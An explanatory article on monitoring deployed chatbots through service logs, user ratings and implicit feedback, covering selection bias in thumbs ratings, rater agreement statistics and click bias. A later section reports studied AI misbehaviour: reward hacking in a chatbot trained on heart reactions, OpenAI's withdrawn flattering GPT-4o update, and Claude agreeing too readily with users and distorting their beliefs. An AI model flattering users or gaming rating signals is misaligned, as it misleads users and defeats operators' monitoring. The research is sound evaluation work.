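# Monitoring deployed chatbots through service logs and user feedback

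## What a deployed chatbot records and what monitoring tries to learn

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Once the public can use a chatbot, its operator accumulates a record of the exchanges and can try to learn about satisfaction and efficacy from it. Satisfaction is how well the user thinks the exchange went. Efficacy is whether the exchange achieved its purpose, such as a correct answer, a solved task or better health. Evidence of satisfaction is easy to collect, but evidence of efficacy usually isn't, so much of the research on monitoring concerns how far satisfaction can be used to estimate efficacy.

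### One exchange and its log entry

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases, which were open to patients in Germany from September 2025 to January 2026. A patient scans a code on a leaflet and types a question. The software searches the clinical guideline for that disease, which the developers have stored as separate passages, and ranks the passages by how well they match the question. It drops the weak matches and pastes up to eight passages into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The model, a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then writes a reply, following instructions to keep to the guideline, and a further step attaches sources to its sentences. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented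 generation.

Each reply has like and dislike buttons. A patient who presses dislike chooses a reason from a menu, such as factual inaccuracy or lack of detail, and any patient can add a comment. A follow-up question such as "and for how long?" would be useless as a search query, so the software first uses the earlier messages to rewrite it as a complete question.

A turn is one user message and the system's reply, and a conversation is a series of turns under one session identifier. The service log stores the messages, their times, the model version and any ratings. A careful operator also keeps the retrieved passages, because without them it is hard to tell later whether a bad answer came from the model, the search or an old document. Wilhelmi and colleagues stored conversations under random identifiers and did not require accounts. This protects patients somewhat, but it also means that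 a person who returns after three weeks may appear to be a new user.

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a like, a star rating or a comment. Implicit feedback is a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that an analyst infers from what the user does or writes next, such as rephrasing the same question. Users often can't tell whether an answer was correct, so operators also use outside judges. These may be clinicians who read a sample of conversations, or automated graders, which are language models that score or label conversations against a written rubric.

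### Why tests before release leave the question open

Developers test chatbots before release, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme, but real users ask different questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares questions that a program generated from a document collection with questions that people supplied in a survey before launch. The generated questions were specific and well formed, and they covered the whole collection. People's questions were short, often a single phrase, and concentrated on a few urgent matters such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of them needed either live data or an explicit refusal. The standard synthetic test includes neither kind, because a question generated from a document has its answer in that document.

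Users also leave details out of their requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that conversation logs show this happens often, while most tests supply everything in one message. In its simulations, 15 models performed 39% worse on average, across six tasks, when the request emerged over several turns. The models guessed at missing details early, then relied on those guesses and did not recover. Those models are now old, and the 39% figure may be out of date. Testing on single messages has persisted, though. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks and classed 91.9% of them as single-turn. Such questions reveal little about how a chatbot would handle a patient with a chronic disease who returns over weeks with a new symptom or a changed prescription.

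Operators also change a chatbot after deployment by replacing the model, editing its instructions and updating its document store, so a benchmark score describes only the version tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology named the pace of vendors' releases as an obstacle to monitoring. Problems also arise when the documents become outdated, so the review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends checks on version control and on performance after guideline updates.

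### From reply to outcome

One reply from the rheumatology chatbots was wrong because of this ageing. It stated that no Janus kinase (JAK) inhibitor, a class of anti-inflammatory drug, had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The guideline in the store supported the statement, but regulators had since approved at least one. Checking the reply against the retrieved passages would not have caught the error.

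Wilhelmi and colleagues do not report what the patient made of that reply. The table follows an imaginary patient who liked it.

| Step | What happens | Trace in the service log |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The chatbot gives the outdated statement about the drug | The full text, though not whether it is true |
| User's opinion | The patient finds the answer clear and believes it | A rating or comment if the patient leaves one; perhaps a hint in the next message |
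| User's action | The patient does not raise the drug at the next appointment | None, unless the patient returns and mentions it |
| Outcome | The patient misses a treatment that might have helped | None; this takes medical records or follow-up |

Occasionally the log alone is enough to reveal such an error. Wilhelmi and colleagues quote a user's comment that "Rinvoq and Xeljanz are approved for ankylosing spondylitis", and both drugs are JAK inhibitors. But a correction like that comes from someone who already knew the answer, and the mistake is most dangerous for patients who don't know enough to notice it.

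Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, similarly divide the assumptions behind health benchmarks into two kinds. Researchers can test the first kind from conversation data alone. A plausible example is the assumption that users mention the symptoms that matter. The second kind concerns what people go on to do, and testing it requires outcome data and behavioural studies. When Raman and colleagues re-analysed one randomised trial in healthcare, the gap between benchmark and deployment split about evenly between the two kinds. The even split may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from a single trial, but it suggests that even a perfect reading of the conversations would leave a large part of the gap unexplained.

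Users' opinions of a reply may reveal little about its accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took patients' questions from an online health platform, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to judge the answers' accuracy. Lay participants then rated a selection of these answers alongside doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each one. The participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow them. The model is old, and a current one would presumably make fewer errors, but the finding is about how readers judge answers.

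A later survey is a little more encouraging. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen short chatbot exchanges about common health complaints. Between 62% and 87% of participants judged each accurate reply to be accurate, while 11% to 36% judged each inaccurate reply to be accurate, so as a group they could tell good advice from bad. The situations were hypothetical, however, and no clinician checked the researchers' decisions about which replies were accurate. A service log also usually holds at most one person's rating of any given reply, and individual ratings can be wrong. More than a third of these participants accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

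### Agreement between raters, corrected for chance

If users can't be relied on to spot errors, someone else has to grade the replies, and those grades need checking too. Studies check them by having two raters grade the same items and reporting how well they agree. Raw percentage agreement overstates how reliable the raters are. If 95% of replies are safe, for example, two raters who mark every reply "safe" without reading it will still agree every time.

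Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove the luck. They share one form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, the older and more common one, estimates it from how often each rater gives each verdict, assuming the raters judge independently.

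*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example from psychiatry, in which two raters assessed 19 patients for antisocial personality disorder. Both said no for 16 patients and yes for one, and they split on the other two. They therefore agreed on 17 of 19 patients, or 89%. Each rater said no 17 times, so chance agreement under kappa's formula is (17/19)² + (2/19)², about 0.81. That leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, and kappa is only 0.44. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one verdict dominates. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. Safe replies will normally make up a much larger share than that of a medical chatbot's output.

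The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which assumes that raters agree by chance only when a rater is unsure and in effect guesses. Its chance term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one verdict. Here q is 17/19, the chance term is about 0.19, and AC1 is 0.87. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered scales such as "incorrect, partly correct, correct". Wilhelmi and colleagues chose both coefficients because their categories were very unbalanced.

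The counts are more informative here than either AC1 (0.87) or kappa (0.44). The two raters flagged three patients between them and agreed on one. That should worry anyone who cares mainly about rare positive cases, such as someone looking for unsafe replies, and AC1 mostly hides this disagreement. Kappa is very imprecise with only 19 patients (its standard error is 0.33).

Verbal labels add to the confusion. Many papers call a value above 0.6 "substantial", following a scale made for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale does not carry over to AC1, but Wilhelmi and colleagues apply it to Gwet's coefficients anyway. Agreement scores also count matching ratings as a success even when the raters had different reasons. In an example from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and an automated grader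 both marked a medical answer as incomplete. The clinician did so because it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, and the grader because it lacked contraindications such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

### Spoken dialogue systems and web search

Researchers met most of these problems long before large language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to predict users' satisfaction with spoken dialogue systems, such as an automated train enquiry line. The evaluator first lists the facts that caller and system must exchange: departure city, arrival city, time of day, the train's departure time. Comparing the facts exchanged in each dialogue with the correct ones gives a kappa, which serves as the measure of task success. The evaluator also counts costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent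 on repairing misunderstandings, and asks callers how satisfied they were. Multiple linear regression, a statistical fitting method, then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, each cᵢ is a cost, α and wᵢ are the weights, and N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Once the weights are known, the evaluator can predict callers' satisfaction from the dialogues alone.

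Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen callers and two systems. When they fitted the weights to user satisfaction, task success had a weight of 0.40 and repairs had a weight of 0.78. System A had higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66), but system B scored higher overall because its callers spent far less time correcting it. The example shows how a system that irritates callers less can outscore one that gets the train right more often. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the invented data are not evidence about real callers.

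PARADISE's authors urged caution about applying a set of weights to other systems or tasks. The method also depends on a list of correct facts, which an open-ended chatbot doesn't have. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* calls PARADISE a common baseline but says that in practice evaluators now use it much less, because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

Search engines also had no list of correct answers, but they could record clicks. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, fitted a browser with software that recorded people's behaviour at work and asked them how satisfied they were. Behaviour was associated with stated satisfaction, and the best models of satisfaction with individual pages combined clicks, time spent and how the user left a result or ended the search. A popular rule of thumb, described by Kim,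 Awadallah and colleagues (2014) in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, counts a click as satisfied only if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds.

Clicks are systematically misleading, however. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked students' eye movements as they searched with Google, and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. Students favoured whichever result came first, a tendency the researchers call trust bias. The quality of the surrounding results also influenced their clicks. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, give counts showing that relevance affected clicks but position affected them more. When the more relevant result was first in Google's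 own order, students clicked it in 20 of 36 cases and the second result in 2. When a swap put the more relevant result second, they clicked it in 9 of 36 cases and the top result in 12.

Their remedy was to have the search engine swap neighbouring results at random and count clicks only on the lower result of each pair. Both results then get their clicks from the same unfavourable position, so the position effect cancels out. A chatbot that shows one reply at a time has no neighbouring result to swap, so its operator has to create the comparison by randomly giving different users different versions.

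## Ratings that users give on purpose

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer buttons for rating their replies. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's rating system worked in its first years. In May 2023, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button opened a text box with checkboxes based on the common "helpful, honest and harmless" criteria for chatbots. Users who asked for a new reply could mark it as better, worse or the same. A year later, a thumbs-down led to a menu of reasons, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two replies and asked the user to pick one. Users could not change a rating after submitting it, even if they later found out that the answer was wrong.

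A thumbs up or down records only whether the user liked the reply. A star scale also records how much, though people differ in what they mean by three stars. Reasons chosen from a menu are easy to count, but the menu contains only the reasons its designer thought of. A choice between two replies is most like the swapped search results described earlier. One person judges both replies to the same question, so a rater's generosity doesn't favour either.

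Comment boxes give the most detail and are the hardest to interpret. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds scientific papers and writes reports with citations. In their comments, users complained most often that reports lacked depth or had citation problems. Some people seemed to treat the feedback box as a way to continue the conversation, possibly because Asta's report-writing tool did not accept follow-up questions.

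### What a click stores

When someone rates a reply from Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may use it for research and for training models. By default, Anthropic does not train on conversations from its business products, but rating a reply allows it to. Administrators of business accounts on Claude's developer console can switch off the rating buttons for everyone in the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console*.

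These rules protect users but limit what an analyst can learn. Once the company has removed the ID, an analyst presumably can't check whether the person who clicked thumbs-up came back a week later to say that the advice had failed. Anthropic also keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which creates a bias, because anyone comparing this year's conversations with last year's may have only the rated ones.

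### Who clicks, and how often

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey platform. They were looking for people who had given feedback, and 84% of the respondents had. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were the most common kind (76% had used them), followed by ratings of regenerated replies (63%) and written comments (29%). Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Respondents who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the system or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Respondents who had used none of the three methods most often said they didn't know the option existed.

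About half of the respondents who used thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Service logs suggest a much lower rate for users in general. The difference may arise partly because the survey sought out people who give feedback. Respondents could also reasonably have counted a session in which they rated only one reply out of twenty, and they may have overestimated how often they click.

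How often users leave ratings varies widely between systems. At the high end, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes eleven participants who used an AI system to analyse genetic data. The researchers asked them to submit feedback on every completed analysis. At the low end, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's public chatbot, which users can add only by pressing and holding a message. The rates for thumbs ratings in Asta and in Google's internal coding assistant, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes, fall between the two.

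| System | Feedback | Rating rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic analysis agent | Form that participants were supposed to complete after each analysis | 96 forms for 111 conversations (86.5%) | *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns; 2% of conversations | *Reading Between the Lines* |
| Asta | Thumbs | Under 2% of reports | Haddad and colleagues |
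| Meta AI | Love reaction | About 0.1% of messages | Han and colleagues |

The denominators differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Google's two figures come from the same clicks, but the rate is more than three times higher when the unit is a conversation. In the genomics study, one analysis could extend over several conversations, and the researchers did not read the conversations to see which ones called for feedback. They therefore treat 86.5% as a conservative estimate of compliance. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is several hundredfold, which is too large for the choice of unit to explain. Explicitly asking a small group of committed participants for feedback seems to matter a great deal, and hiding the reaction behind a long press probably does too.

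A large service usually gets enough ratings even when users rate few responses. If users rate 1% of 100,000 responses and 80% of the ratings are favourable, the margin of random error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Ten times the traffic would cut it to less than one point. But more traffic would not correct the bias that arises if people who rate responses differ from those who don't.

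### How selection distorts the positivity rate

Suppose that a share s of users is satisfied. Satisfied users rate with probability a, always with a thumbs-up, and dissatisfied users rate with probability b, always with a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up then make up a share sa of all users and the thumbs-down a share (1 − s)b, so

positivity rate = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose 100,000 users each receive one reply, and 70% of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 1% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the operator receives 1,400 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, for a positivity rate of about 82%. If the shares are instead 1% and 3%, the operator receives 700 thumbs-up and 900 thumbs-down, and the positivity rate is about 44%, even though satisfaction is the same. The rating rate is 1.7% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so the operator can't use it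 to detect the change in who clicks.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. If P is the positivity rate, then

P / (1 − P) = [s / (1 − s)] × (a / b)

The distortion depends only on the ratio a/b, so a bigger button that doubles both a and b will bring in twice as many ratings without changing the distortion.

Estimates of user satisfaction depend heavily on an unknown ratio, which is how likely satisfied users are to leave a rating compared with dissatisfied users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Claude, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. If both groups were equally likely to leave a rating, about 80% of users would be satisfied. If satisfied users were twice as likely to leave one, the share would be about 66%, and if dissatisfied users were three times as likely, it would be about 92%.

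Trends in the positivity rate have the same weakness. Claude's rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. Better models may well account for much of that rise, but an increase in a/b by a factor of about 1.9 could have produced all of it without any change in satisfaction. Adding a menu of reasons after a thumbs-down might raise a/b, because it makes complaining slower than praising. The positivity rate is safer for comparing two versions of a chatbot that similar users rate in the same weeks through the same buttons. If a/b is equal for both versions, the one with the higher positivity rate has a larger share of satisfied users, although the gap between the rates may differ from the gap in satisfaction.

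It is possible to avoid assumptions about the non-raters altogether, at a price. The pessimistic extreme is that everyone who didn't click was dissatisfied, and the optimistic extreme is that they were all satisfied. The true share must lie between them:

thumbs-up / all responses ≤ share satisfied ≤ (all responses − thumbs-down) / all responses

These bounds assume only that people's ratings reflect what they think. They run from 1.4% to 99.7% in the first example above and from 0.7% to 99.1% in the second. Both ranges contain the true 70%, but they are too wide to guide a decision. The distance between the bounds is always 1 minus the rating rate, so it stays close to 100 percentage points for any chatbot that relies on volunteers. At the genomics study's rating rate of 86.5%, it would be 13.5 points.

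An operator can therefore learn more from asking a small random sample of users directly, if most of them answer, than from a very large number of spontaneous clicks. An easier alternative is to state a plausible range for a/b and report the range of satisfaction that follows, as with the 66% to 92% for Claude. That range is only as accurate as the guess about a/b, but readers can see the guess.

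### What ratings go along with

Even if corrected for selection, ratings would only show the share of users who were satisfied. To find out what else ratings reflect, researchers have compared them with other measures.

The most encouraging result comes from Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which compared users' ratings of the company's Copilot chatbot with a language model's judgments of whether it had completed their tasks. The study took about 100,000 US conversations that had at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a second sample of about 100,000 from all conversations. A language model sorted the conversations by work activity, following a standard list of 332 activities from a US government-sponsored database of occupations. Across activities, the share of ratings that were positive correlated at above 0.75 with the share of conversations in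 which Copilot was judged to have completed the task. On both measures, Copilot did relatively badly at generating images and analysing data.

This is good evidence that thumbs carry some information about which kinds of task go well. It is weaker evidence about any one conversation, because averaging over thousands of ratings removes individual quirks that would otherwise hide the pattern. The users and the automated grader could also miss the same errors, since a fluent answer with a wrong number may look like a completed task to both. Tomlinson and colleagues based most of their analysis on the sample of all conversations because they expected strong selection bias in the rated ones.

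A study of ChatGPT use quoted in National Review found a similar agreement between direct user feedback and an automated classifier of satisfaction. Messages asking for information or advice did better on both measures than messages asking the chatbot to produce something. An operator whose overall positivity rate rises should therefore check whether users have just started asking for different things.

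Ratings also correlate with features of a reply that have little to do with whether it is right. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports on a health-coaching chatbot that collected ratings from 1 to 5. Replies that arrived within 10 seconds averaged 4.25, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. Highly rated messages averaged 2,123 characters, against 1,275 for those with low ratings. Average ratings also fell from 4.36 in the first five turns of a conversation to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn onwards. The correlations with response time (−0.18) and length (0.07) were small, so most of the variation had other causes. Long replies may also have been more useful, and people with difficult problems may have had longer conversations. But differences of this size could easily mislead an operator that judged a slower, more careful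 model by its average rating.

Han and colleagues studied whether new Meta AI users who gave good ratings came back, by recording who was still active between days 8 and 14. When the share of heart reactions on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These estimates control for first-day usage and other factors. But only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 10-point difference separates a small group of enthusiasts from everybody else, and enthusiasts might have stayed anyway.

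First-time Asta users who clicked thumbs-up were likely to return, and those who took no action were the least likely. Among more experienced users, clicking through to a cited paper was at least as good a sign of return as a thumbs-up. These clicks were also far more common, occurring on at least 15% of the paper-finding tool's reports, so Haddad and colleagues chose them as their main measure of success. Returning is weak evidence that the tool works well, because a researcher may return to Asta either because the last report was excellent or because a deadline is close and nothing else is as quick.

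### What happens when a developer trains on ratings

Han and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They used it to score replies from ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried it, so the scores forecast hearts very accurately. Han and colleagues also make the stronger claim that hearts are a solid proxy for satisfaction, based mainly on the association between hearts and returning users.

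Hearts were concentrated in conversations where users bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. Users seldom gave a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the prediction model learned to score valid refusals low. Trying to filter such cases out of the training data helped only slightly.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the moderate version received 9.7% more heart reactions and the aggressive version 28% more. If the starting rate was about 0.1%, the aggressive version gained roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive and bubbly tone. When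 the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot began to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness scores, which came from a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell in both the moderate and aggressive versions.

That closing line is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI had a similar problem with a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. A rise in the positivity rate after such training is hard to interpret because the developer has trained the chatbot to produce it.

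### High ratings for conversations that may mislead

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more serious problem, which is that users may approve of conversations that leave them worse off. Their study covers Claude, and the lead author worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A single transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

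- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. Most often Claude had agreed too readily with something the user already suspected.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral verdicts to the chatbot, such as whether a partner's behaviour is abusive.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by asking for the exact text of a message to an ex-partner and then sending it.

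Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three types at that level, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week of December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues used the thumbs data for their analysis of ratings because Anthropic retains it for longer. They drew roughly 43,000 rated interactions from each month between October 2024 and October 2025, plus a smaller number from November. One language model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm. It also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The researchers compared the share of positive ratings in each group with the share across all the rated interactions.

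| Kind of distortion | Positivity rate where the potential was moderate or severe | Positivity rate where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Substantially below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Substantially below baseline |

The top row is the most worrying for anyone who monitors a chatbot through ratings. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief with Claude's help were more likely than average to click thumbs-up. One would expect this if they didn't know the belief was false, and it fits the earlier finding about lay readers and inaccurate medical answers. In the other two rows, ratings fell once the harm had occurred, and users often expressed regret in the conversations. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later told it that the words hadn't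 felt like their own.

However, the way the researchers detected realised harm partly explains this contrast. For realised action distortion, they instructed the grading model to look for regret that the user connected with the AI's influence. Users who have just written that Claude talked them into a mistake are unlikely to click thumbs-up, so low ratings in that group are almost inevitable. The signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users. Users who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again are missing from both groups. The figure for value judgements may also rest on few cases, because the researchers found no realised example in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

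The comparison for potential harm isn't circular in this way and is the stronger result, but the grading was imprecise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. On a four-level scale, that still allows many disagreements between mild and moderate, and the researchers drew their dividing line between those two levels.

Another difficulty, which Sharma and colleagues stress, is that the raters chose themselves. By the odds formula above, a group of conversations can have a higher positivity rate because more of its users are satisfied or because its satisfied users are more inclined to click. Someone who has just received emotional support may be more likely to want to express thanks than someone who has just fixed a spreadsheet, and the hearts at Meta clustered in emotional support conversations. The researchers checked whether the mix of topics explained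 the pattern and found the pattern consistently across topics. This makes differences in users' inclination to click a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because that inclination can also differ within a topic.

There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply. A user who asked whether a friend was "toxic" and got a confident yes might have been just as happy with a reply that helped them think it through. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this. They also apply each rating to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up for a helpful last message may count in favour of a conversation that went wrong much earlier. They make the more modest argument that ratings ought to be lower if users noticed and disliked this kind of influence.

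In the thumbs data, moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common over time, with a sharp increase around June 2025, although it stayed below 10% of rated conversations. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it developed over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any model. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. As models improve, fewer people will complain about broken code, so personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. The share of rated conversations about software did fall over the period.

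Sharma and colleagues also tested whether topics became more popular in the months when their conversations carried more of this potential. The monthly correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. They explain that a positive correlation could appear even if users dislike such conversations, so it doesn't show that users seek them out. Suppose users dislike being steered in every topic, but mind it least when talking about mental health. If Claude steers people more in all topics, usage will fall least in mental health, and that topic's share of the total will rise along with the steering.

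Thumbs ratings can affect future chatbots through preference models, which developers train to predict which reply people will prefer and then use to guide chatbot training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite a disempowering answer. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger selections. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed roughly the same, so this model neither favored such replies, as the raw thumbs ratings appeared to, nor discouraged them.

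Sharma and colleagues also suggest a more benign explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer. Deferring isn't harmful in itself under their definition. Patients defer to doctors all the time, and someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to let a chatbot do it and never regret the choice. If so, the high ratings accurately reflect users' satisfaction, and "disempowerment" is too strong a word for many of these conversations. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user would still endorse the choice a month later. Sharma and colleagues propose interviewing users and following them over several sessions to find out.

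## Satisfaction read from what users write and do next

Most users never rate a reply, but many react to it. They correct it, complain, say thank you, ask the same question in different words, press the button for a new reply, copy the text or leave. A service log can capture much of this without extra effort from the user, so this implicit feedback covers far more conversations than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. But an analyst has to infer what each reaction means.

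### Sorting users' reactions

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts users' messages into one positive category and four negative ones, using a taxonomy that the same researchers proposed in 2024. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to adapt a cake recipe for a party, and the chatbot doubles the recipe, which serves four. The table lists messages the user might send afterwards, the category each belongs to, and another possible reason for sending it.

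| What the user does | Category | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that ten people are coming | Make aware with correction | The user had not mentioned the number before |
| Writes "that can't be right" when the new version more than doubles the baking time | Make aware without correction | The user is wrong about baking times |
| Asks what size of tin to use | Ask for clarification | The user is happy with the recipe and has moved on to the next step |
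| Asks about the tin again, in other words, after a long reply about types of tin | Repeat or rephrase | The user has thought of a more precise question |
| Writes "great, thanks" when the chatbot gives a size | Positive feedback | The user is being polite and will look elsewhere |

This conversation has four negative messages and one positive one, but the user may well have ended up with a good recipe. An operator would rate the conversation as poor if it averaged over the messages, but as a success if it looked only at the last one.

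Corrections are especially hard to interpret because people often find out what they want by seeing something else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The taxonomy classifies this as "make aware with correction", although nothing was wrong with the first recipe. To remove such cases from real conversations, the researchers had a language model decide whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback. A person checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%. So roughly half of the apparent criticism probably reflected individual preference, which is useful for personalising a chatbot but is weak evidence of whether it has become worse.

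Users' actions are no easier to interpret than their words. Someone who asks for a new reply may have disliked the first one, or may want several slogans to choose from. Copying text suggests that it was useful, but some people copy an answer to check it elsewhere. In the Asta research assistant, most readers opened the sections of a report in order, though many also went back to earlier sections or to the introduction. Going back could be a sign of close interest or of confusion.

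Haddad and colleagues found that users' behaviour in Asta was related to report quality. When a language model judged a report to be of high quality, readers clicked through to a cited paper 5.5% of the time, against 3.8% for low-quality reports. They returned to the tool 62.3% of the time after a high-quality report and 54.7% after a low-quality one. These differences are large enough to help compare thousands of reports but too small to be much use in judging a single one, since many people came back after a bad report and most didn't click on anything in a good one.

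Silence is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret. A user who leaves after one reply may have got what they needed or given up. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues could use the way people ended a web search as evidence because they had also asked those people how satisfied they were. Chatbot operators usually have no such answers. They can check whether the same person soon asks the same question again, but only if the log links the two visits, and the check misses anyone who went to a rival chatbot or a colleague.

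Whether users give up after a bad answer may also depend on how well they understand chatbots. *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023) cites earlier research in which people's experience of a conversational agent's failures depended on their knowledge of the technology. Someone who knows that a chatbot often improves after a precise correction may send one where a newcomer would close the window. If so, most of the complaints an operator counts will come from experienced users.

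### What public logs contain

Companies rarely publish their service logs, so most outside research on implicit feedback uses two public collections. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds one million conversations with 25 language models, in over 150 languages and from more than 210,000 internet addresses. WildChat holds more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

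The people in the two collections had different reasons for chatting. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the LMSYS conversations tend to be short and include many odd or badly defined tasks because they come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors test and compare models. WildChat's users, who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, mostly had everyday tasks and longer conversations. Neither group is a random sample of people who use chatbots, and people who agree to share their conversations may well avoid private subjects.

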